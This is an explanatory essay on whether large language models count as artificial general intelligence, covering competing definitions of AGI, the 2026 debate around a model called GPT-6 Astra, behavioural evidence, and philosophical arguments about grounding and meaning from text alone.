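# Whether large language models count as AGI: breadth of text and lack of physical experience

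## What AGI, language model and physical experience mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth and depth of ability that humans have. Breadth is the range of domains a system can handle, and depth is how well it performs in each. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks first trained to predict text, using far more text than anyone could read. They now answer questions in almost every field, and researchers disagree about whether that makes them AGI.

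The disagreement intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Musser spoke to people on both sides for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first language models. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has, and would learn and reason better. Other critics care less about how much a model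 has read than about the senses, body and action that reading leaves out.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition of AGI, a test for it or a threshold of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Much of the dispute is therefore about what words mean, including the seemingly uncontroversial term "language model".

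### How developers make a language model

Training starts with text and code, which software splits into tokens. Each token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the embeddings for a stretch of text to compute a probability for every possible next token. If the text reads "the kettle is too hot to" and the next word is "touch", a model that gave "touch" a probability of 0.2 receives a penalty of −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. With a probability of 0.8, the penalty would be about 0.22. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To keep the penalty low across so much text, a model has to learn grammar and also a good deal about the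 things the text describes, such as kettles.

Language models take in text directly, whereas people read it with their eyes or, in braille, with their fingers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), treats this as a form of perception that humans lack and that loses some information, as models' trouble with spelling illustrates. A model may receive "kettle" as one or two units rather than six letters.

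After this stage, a model continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. For many tasks, the model also attempts problems, such as in mathematics or programming, a checker tests the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most leading models also learn from images, and often from sound. Software typically cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the network processes alongside the numbers for words.

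"Trained only on text" describes GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, quite accurately. It is a poor description of a model that, like Astra, operates a computer for its user. But it still partly applies to today's systems. Burnell and colleagues call text an essential part of how these systems learn about language and the world. The pictures and sounds they learn from are mostly recordings that people made for their own purposes, and touch, smell and the body's sense of its own state play almost no part.

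People also say "the model" when they mean the model plus the software around it, and that software can change the results a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, since developers often don't disclose its parts and it may not be possible to test them separately. They admit that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

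### Which definitions of AGI include physical tasks

Early predictions of human-level machines included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare, tell jokes and grease a car. A later proposal, the "coffee test", required a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world as machines kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A sceptic might say this change simply made AGI easier to achieve, but it could equally reflect a discovery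 that machines can have cognitive abilities without physical ones.

The most abstract definition in use predates language models by a decade, and strictly speaking it defines intelligence rather than AGI. For Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. Its score is

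$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. No algorithm can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate a score exactly. Legg and Hutter do not tie intelligence to particular senses, surroundings or hardware, and they want to measure chatbots, flies and robots on one scale. Physical tasks count as environments like any others, but a realistic kitchen presumably needs a long description and so would add very little to the sum. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the measure, treating progress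 in AI as a rise in this hypothetical score. The measure has no threshold for AGI, so it can't by itself settle whether a given model qualifies.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention physical work, but read literally it covers jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so whether a system without hands could qualify depends on how much of the economy's value comes from such jobs. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", doubted that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, and it is now old. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), new principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published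 in April 2026 put less weight on AGI. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or depth, which runs from "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill), "Expert" (at least the 90th) and "Exceptional" (at least the 99th) to "Superhuman". The other axis is generality, or breadth, which separates narrow systems from general ones. A pocket calculator, Musser's example, is superhuman and narrow. To count as general at some level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging AGI".

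Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They add that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require. Experiments can test this possibility, for example by checking whether a system that has never been in a kitchen can learn to reason well about kitchens. Whether AGI includes physical skills such as cooking is a separate question about how to define the term.

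In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They say a system that lags behind people in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They list motor control as one entry under "generation", next to writing and speech. They leave open how to combine the entries into a score, so it's hard to tell how much an inability to move would lower it.

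Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, required AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results, and gave each domain a tenth of the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the abilities in that theory that they left out, including smell, touch, the sense of movement and motor abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately omitted physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They kept sight and hearing as two of the ten domains, so a system that handled only text could score at most 80%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition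 does not specify whether performing when prompted is enough, whereas OpenAI's charter requires a highly autonomous system.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and concludes that current models qualify. The comparison is with an individual person, who is good at many things and very bad at others. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, reports that the definition doesn't require perfection, a humanlike mind or motor ability.

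| Definition | What the system must do | Do physical tasks count? | Could a text-only system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals across computable environments, with most weight on simple ones | Yes, like any other task | It gets a score; there is no pass mark |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | The wording leaves it open | Only if most of the value lies in work done through text |
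| Morris and colleagues | Reach a set level of human skill on most of a wide range of tasks | They add generality; AGI doesn't require them | In principle |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | No, though sight and hearing do | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do | No | Probably |

Some definitions of AGI still include physical ability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included competent cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five proposed tests of AGI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that gives half its weight to the average of several cognitive scores and half to sensorimotor ability. A system that is perfect on every cognitive test but unable to move anything would score 0.5 on that measure and 100% on the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, a difference due entirely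 to how the two measures define generality.

### Four meanings of "no physical experience"

The complaint that language models lack physical experience can mean four things, and an answer to one often leaves the others standing.

A lack of physical experience can mean that a model has no senses. This was true of text-only models, but many models now take in pictures and sound, though touch, smell and temperature are mostly missing. Burnell and colleagues think these missing senses could help a system designed for cooking or manufacturing, but left them out of the detailed taxonomy because their importance for intelligent behaviour remains unclear. Some machines have senses that people lack, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

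Lack of physical experience can also mean that a model doesn't act. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns something from having chosen to push it. In the first stage of training, the model's prediction doesn't change the next word of the text. Legg and Hutter criticise passive tests of intelligence on similar grounds, arguing that success in the real world takes more than "an insightful spectator". *Physical AI* (2026) defines "Physical AGI" as acting both on the knowledge it has and to gain knowledge for later tasks. Later training weakens the objection that models don't act, since a model can write a program and get feedback when the program crashes, but all of this happens inside a computer.

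Having a living body is different from being able to sense and act. Living things get hungry, feel pain, sense their own heartbeat and can die, and a robot with cameras and arms does none of this. A person with near-total paralysis is fully alive but can do very little, so examples of brilliant people who could barely move answer the objection that language models can't act, but not the objection that they aren't alive. Legg and Hutter treat the pain of touching something hot as an internal interpretation of the state of the world, in effect a reward signal, and for simplicity they count it as part of the environment. Those who think life matters to intelligence would reply that a number received from outside is a poor substitute for a body that can be harmed.

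Finally, the complaint can be about meaning. A model may learn that "kettle" goes with "boil" and "spout", and that those words go with still others, without connecting any of them to an actual kettle. Researchers call the missing connection grounding, and they disagree about whether a camera would supply it or text already supplies enough. The best-known version of the worry is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. A person inside follows rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies without understanding any Chinese. Legg and Hutter answer that understanding matters to them only so far as it affects measurable performance. Morris and colleagues similarly define AGI by capabilities and set aside the processes behind them. On definitions like these, a missing body or missing meaning counts against a model only where it makes the model worse at some task, so anyone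 who thinks it counts regardless has to reject the definition.

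## The case that language models already are AGI

Most people who say that AGI has arrived define it by capabilities, so they have to decide how much capability is enough. Blaise Agüera y Arcas requires the least. In 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, he and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist who once directed research at Google, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the chatbots of the day were AGI even though they invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared the models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Later machines were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already a general-purpose computer because its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions to do very different kinds of work.

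### Why predicting text might be enough

Earlier AI systems mostly did one job. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider even a system that does many tasks narrow if engineers had to choose each task in advance and train the system on it. They think language models no longer have this limit and are general in five respects: topics, tasks, languages, kinds of input and output, and the ability to follow instructions for something new.

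They put most weight on the ability to follow new instructions, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a user might explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, and the model could answer "give" and "take". It can do this without anyone collecting equiantonyms to train it on, and without any change to its parameters. So the range of tasks extends beyond those in the training text to whatever a user can describe.

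Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim in ways that critics sometimes overlook. It covered information tasks that people can do, that users can pose and models can answer in ordinary language, and whose results can be measured. They thought models were competent at almost all of these. They also wanted to treat general intelligence as a scorecard with many entries rather than a yes or no, which is slightly inconsistent with declaring that models already have it. They declared it because they saw a real break between systems that can only do preset tasks and systems that can take on new ones, however badly.

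Agüera y Arcas repeated the argument in September 2026, when he told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". A language model, like a chess engine, trains on one task, but he thinks predicting text is special because doing it well takes so much knowledge of the world. Predicting the next line of a proof takes some mathematics, and predicting what a character in a novel will say takes some idea of what the character knows and wants. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or compose music, but he says that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can call on other software where they are weak.

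In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas recalls that when his team at Google worked on next-word prediction for phone keyboards in 2015, he knew of nobody who expected it to lead to general intelligence. He changed his mind in 2021, when he spent time talking to LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. LaMDA could write a short working program that wasn't in its training data, explain why a joke was funny and apply a term he had just made up. It did these things poorly by today's standards, but he concluded that further progress was a matter of scale and adjustment.

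The argument from prediction has a gap. Predicting text perfectly might well require almost everything people know, but no model predicts perfectly, and shortcuts can greatly reduce a model's error. The training task encourages learning about the world but doesn't show how much a particular model has learned, and one researcher's conversations with LaMDA are weak evidence of that. Gary Marcus replied to the original essay within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), comparing it to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that a summer's work could solve computer vision.

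Agüera y Arcas himself thinks that important pieces are missing. He told Poggio Lab that a longer prompt doesn't make up for the lack of long-term memory, because models do worse as old and superseded instructions pile up in it. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. This is consistent with the claim that AGI came with the first language models only if "AGI" means bare generality in that claim and something much more capable in the paper.

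### Judging machines as people judge each other

In a February 2026 Nature article, Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring depth as well as breadth. They exclude any requirement that no individual person meets, such as mastery of every field. The four are a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and David Danks, who works on both data science and philosophy.

Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues don't require superintelligence and treat speed and profitability as possible results of intelligence rather than parts of it. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, but people aren't considered less intelligent for lacking that ability. When critics point out that models confidently state falsehoods, Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and biases too. They also deny that intelligence requires a body or efficient learning.

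Their reply about autonomy is more contentious. They concede that language models don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user sets a task. But they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent, they say, so intelligence doesn't need autonomy. Will Conner, a reader responding to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, found this argument far too hasty. On the view Conner describes, a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and the oracle example simply assumes that this view is wrong.

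Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be judged by the standard people use for one another. People infer understanding from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence builds up. Chen and colleagues think models have already provided more of this evidence than most people ever do. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do current language models.

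The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also writing on Daily Nous, thinks the important step is the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Alan Turing precisely defined a universal computer, one that can do what any other computer can do when given a description of that computer. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the idea to intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention the view that nobody has general intelligence, call it coherent, and set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. That seems reasonable for their purpose, since a person who denies that humans are generally intelligent has no use for the term "AGI".

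*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the article treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. Someone could agree that language models have general intelligence in the everyday sense but still deny that they are AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because that definition requires a highly autonomous system.

### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three increasingly difficult tiers rather than proposing a single test: Turing-test, expert and superhuman. In February they held that the best models had reached the first two.

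The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. It is named after Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. (This is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article.) Each participant chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. A program as convincing as a real human would therefore be picked as the person half the time.

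Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment on two separate groups and registered their plans beforehand. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human*, the groups were undergraduates and people recruited online, and they played 1,023 games. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the actual human in 73% of its games. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which had the same instructions, in 56% of its games. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's remarks back into questions, in 23%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 21%.

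The 73% win rate does not measure intelligence. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only about 36% of the time, according to Particle.news, although its parameters and knowledge were the same. GPT-4o could write programs and solve algebra problems but did slightly worse than ELIZA. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that participants based their judgments mainly on linguistic style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%). With its best instructions, GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of those games, compared with 66% for humans. Five minutes of small talk shows that a system can hold a conversation, which is all the lowest tier requires.

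For the expert tier, Johnson lists gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

Exams are less convincing as evidence about practical reasoning, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned. When a person passes a law exam, people assume that the person can also handle many related tasks that weren't on it. That assumption isn't safe for a model, because developers may have tuned it closely to that type of question. Tests of longer work are slightly better evidence. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a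 computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with many steps. By these measures, Astra can do a lot of office work but still fails at a good deal of it. The scores don't establish whether an ordinary adult would do better, which is the comparison Chen and colleagues need.

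The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February, Chen and colleagues didn't claim that language models had reached it, and they didn't need to, because hardly any human would qualify. But in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem about how waves focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it. It's hard to think what more AI would have to do in mathematics to reach the superhuman tier.

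These proofs add depth, though not breadth, and only in a field where a computer can check the answer. They also make it harder to compare the models with an individual person. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, which is up to 880,000 hours of running time, or about a century without a break. That looks more like the societies of agents that Bratton and colleagues have in mind than like one very good mathematician.

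The proofs matter most in the argument over "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for the idea that language models only recombine patterns from their training data. These critics infer that models must fail on truly new problems, but no training corpus contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A critic can still describe what the models did as recombination, since human mathematicians also build proofs out of known methods, but that description no longer implies that models must fail on new problems.

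### What Greg Brockman said about Astra

The best-known claim that AGI is here, and also the vaguest, came from OpenAI's president, Brockman. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that at a press briefing on September 3, 2026, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said: "I think it might be about this model." Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes his reasons, which were that models now solve mathematical problems that had been open for a century and can help the economy and people's personal lives.

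At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI. In a later post, quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Brockman wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

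Brockman's claim offers little to test because he didn't apply the definition in OpenAI's charter. His company also sells the model. Marcus told Business Today that Astra met one or two of the ten points in his own definition of AGI. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles also declined to treat Astra's 99.9% score as proof of AGI. Business Standard explains that the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and have fixed rules.

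### Whether behaviour is good enough evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects any inference from behaviour to intelligence. He revived an old thought experiment, best known in the philosopher Ned Block's version, in a comment on Daily Nous. It involves a table that lists every conversation a person could have through a keyboard, with a sensible reply beside each one. A program that only looked up the right row would pass any typed test. Nobody would call the program intelligent, although the people who filled in the table would have to be intelligent to do so.

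Nobody could build the table, because it would need more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Even if only ten next words made sense at each point in a conversation, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible conversations of 100 words, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the table only has to show that something unintelligent could produce the behaviour. He says that how large such a system must be is an open question, and that language models prove it needn't be larger than the universe. But this last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

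The table is a counterexample to any definition of intelligence as passing a typed test. Chen and colleagues come close to such a definition when they define intelligence by the tasks a system can do, but their argument can work without it if behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. A model with a trillion parameters can't store 10<sup>100</sup> replies, so it has to work most of them out. Agüera y Arcas told Poggio Lab that what matters about a model's picture of the world is how well it generalises, and that a look-up table generalises very poorly and a simulation very well. Maudlin's imaginary table never needs to generalise because it already contains every reply. A table that engineers could compile from existing text would fail when a user asked for something new.

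Maudlin's point about background knowledge is harder to answer. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but one who knows that the store is full of imitations should look more carefully. In the same way, he argues, behaviour that shows intelligence in a person may not show it in a machine built to produce humanlike text. Taking that background into account is good reasoning, not bias against machines. He seems to be right, so Chen and colleagues can't simply apply the everyday standard to machines.

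Still, a suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open or taste it. The closest equivalent for language models is to give them problems whose answers nobody has written down, and models now solve many of those. Another reader asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him, and he said that output alone never could. He is then asking for a particular kind of process inside the machine, whatever the machine can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call such criticisms "prescriptive", and answer that if a test passes systems it shouldn't, people should improve the test. This won't satisfy someone who uses "intelligence" to mean whatever goes on in human heads, but that person's disagreement with Chen and colleagues is no longer about what language models can do.

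Alfredo Vannacci made a related objection in a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026). Vannacci argues that people have to infer intelligence in each other because nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour. But engineers built language models, and the operating principle, statistical optimisation of token prediction, is known. In Vannacci's view, that principle already explains what the models do, so there is no need to attribute understanding or intelligence to them. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

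"It predicts tokens" describes what training rewarded, but doesn't explain how a model finds the next step of a proof. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged: "we do not understand why we were successful". Similarly, natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, which is an important fact about brains but doesn't explain how people do long division.

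Vannacci admits that a model's internal complexity makes it difficult to retrace how it reaches its output, but could say that an explanation in terms of numbers and multiplications exists in principle. It does, but human thought presumably also has an explanation in terms of neurons. If a complete mechanical explanation ruled out intelligence, a finished neuroscience would show that people aren't intelligent either. Vannacci's answer is that the concept of intelligence comes from humans, so humans don't need to show that they qualify. That may be true, but Vannacci would still have to say which features of human thinking a machine must share, and knowing how the machine works doesn't answer that.

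In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus name flexibility, reliability, and the ability to carry skills over to unfamiliar situations as features of general intelligence. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI as success on benchmarks, and they argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that they could reason about people.

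Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, which asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, and explained why. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the material included warnings that the evidence was uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models substitute plausible text for judgement.

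The finding is a good reason to distrust agreement on final answers. It doesn't support the researchers' broader claim that similar behaviour gives no insight into the underlying process, because they discovered the difference by looking at more behaviour. Likewise, everything else that pigeons do and fail to do persuades people that they can't reason about photographs. So the best answer to Quattrociocchi and colleagues is to test models more widely, including on whether they express uncertainty when they are likely to be wrong, and to count the results as evidence. Agüera y Arcas complained to Poggio Lab that critics treat one wrong answer from a model as proof of incapacity, which they would never do with a person. But overconfidence across a whole set of judgements is more serious than one wrong answer.

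Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, such as a 2025 estimate that automation by AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This evidence is weaker because the forecast depends on how fast companies change the way they work as well as on what the models can do, and it predates the models of 2026. The news study also covered only models from 2025 or earlier, so someone would have to repeat it with a system like Astra to find out whether the overconfidence is still there.

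## Whether words learned from text alone have meaning

Someone can accept that language models give good answers and still deny that the words mean anything to the models. In 1980, Searle published the Chinese room argument against the claim that a computer would understand Chinese if nobody could tell its typed replies from those of a Chinese speaker. He imagined himself in a room, doing the computer's job without understanding Chinese. The computer does nothing that he doesn't do, so he concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

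Critics answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Neither side has persuaded the other in more than forty years, partly because the argument relies on people's intuitions about a situation nobody has been in.

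### From "only text" to "no meaning"

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), turned Searle's worry into a question about learning. Suppose a person has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more unknown symbols. This would be very hard for an adult. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts, but they can because they already have a language and know a lot about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language. The dictionary only connects symbols with other symbols, so it can't supply what he called grounding.

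Harnad thought some words could get their connection with the world through other words. If a child can recognise horses and stripes, somebody can explain that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the child may then recognise a zebra at first sight. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Many people have never seen a zebra, so never having seen one can't by itself be what is wrong with language models. The problem, if there is one, is that a text-only model has never seen anything, including horses and stripes.

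Harnad's argument was about programs that follow explicit rules for combining symbols. He excluded neural networks, and suggested that a network could learn to connect names with sensory input. Language models are neural networks, but a text-only model receives words and no sensory input, such as the sight of a horse. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore think the same problem arises for these models, because their vectors (lists of numbers) are connected only to other vectors, as the symbols in Harnad's argument were connected only to other symbols.

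Bender and Koller (2020) applied the objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding). In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It may do this well, but it has never come across a coconut on land and cannot find out that "coconut" stands for one.

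Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. A text contains the expressions, which linguists call form, but not the intentions or the objects people are talking about. Bender and Koller argue that a learner who gets only one side of a relation can't work out the relation, so a system that learns from form alone can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

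The conclusion is about what the system means by its words. The sentence "The coconut fell" has a meaning in English no matter who or what produces it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this standing meaning from what a speaker intends to communicate.

The argument might be wrong because text contains more evidence about the world than the word "form" suggests, or because meaning does not require a relation to anything outside language. Researchers have long disagreed about this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

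### How much an ideal reader could work out

Computer code gives the clearest example of text that contains evidence about its own meaning. Programmers often write checks such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which raise an error if the statement after "assert" is false. They mostly write checks that they expect to pass, so a learner that read enough code could work out what "x = 3" does. Ordinary sentences can provide similar evidence, provided that people mostly say true things. For example, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" indicates that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

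Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far an ideal learner could get with such evidence. They let the learner ask directly whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the text around them. One program, μ, can ask any finite number of these questions and must then turn each expression into a representation. Another program, δ, can't ask anything and has to judge from the representations and the context whether two expressions are equal. The learner succeeds if, for all expressions e and e′ and every context κ in which both make sense,

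$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa)$$

where the double brackets stand for the value of an expression in that context.

This always works if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+6", the program goes through all strings in a fixed order, from the shortest up, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at the first match, "8", and records that string's position in the order. It does the same for "4+4" and "3+5", so all three get the same representation without anyone showing the program eight objects.

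Learning meaning from text alone can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a family of short programs that check whether a number n is less than a secret number M. If M is infinite, the answer is always "true". Suppose the learner asks about many values of n, up to 1,000, and every answer is "true". M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. The learner has the same evidence in both cases and builds the same representation, so in one of them it will be wrong about n = 1,001. Asking about more numbers doesn't solve the problem, because M could still be a finite number larger than all of them.

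This is a real impossibility proof, but it uses a very strict standard that allows no mistakes, however large the numbers get. If n can't exceed a million, about 20 questions are enough, because each one can halve the range of possible secrets. A person with excellent eyesight who could test only a finite number of cases would have the same trouble, so missing senses don't explain the failure. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code, since the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on what is happening around the speaker.

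The successful case is also limited, because knowing that "2+6" and "8" match is different from knowing what eight is. Merrill and colleagues grant that if meaning is the link between a word and an object, a system without access to objects can't have meaning in any direct sense.

### Meaning as a concept's role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning is not mainly a link between words and objects. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine could exist, and they can think about an accordion the size of an aphid. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used the two names without knowing that.

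Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends very little on actual stamps. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or track them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. People can recognise all of these as stamps because they know that a stamp is something a sender pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered.

On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, here payment, letters and delivery. Its role can include referring to objects but doesn't have to. If so, the octopus knows quite a lot about coconuts, such as what people do with them, but not what they look like. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who talked about water before anyone knew that water is H₂O. The word already had a meaning then, and chemistry later made the concept richer.

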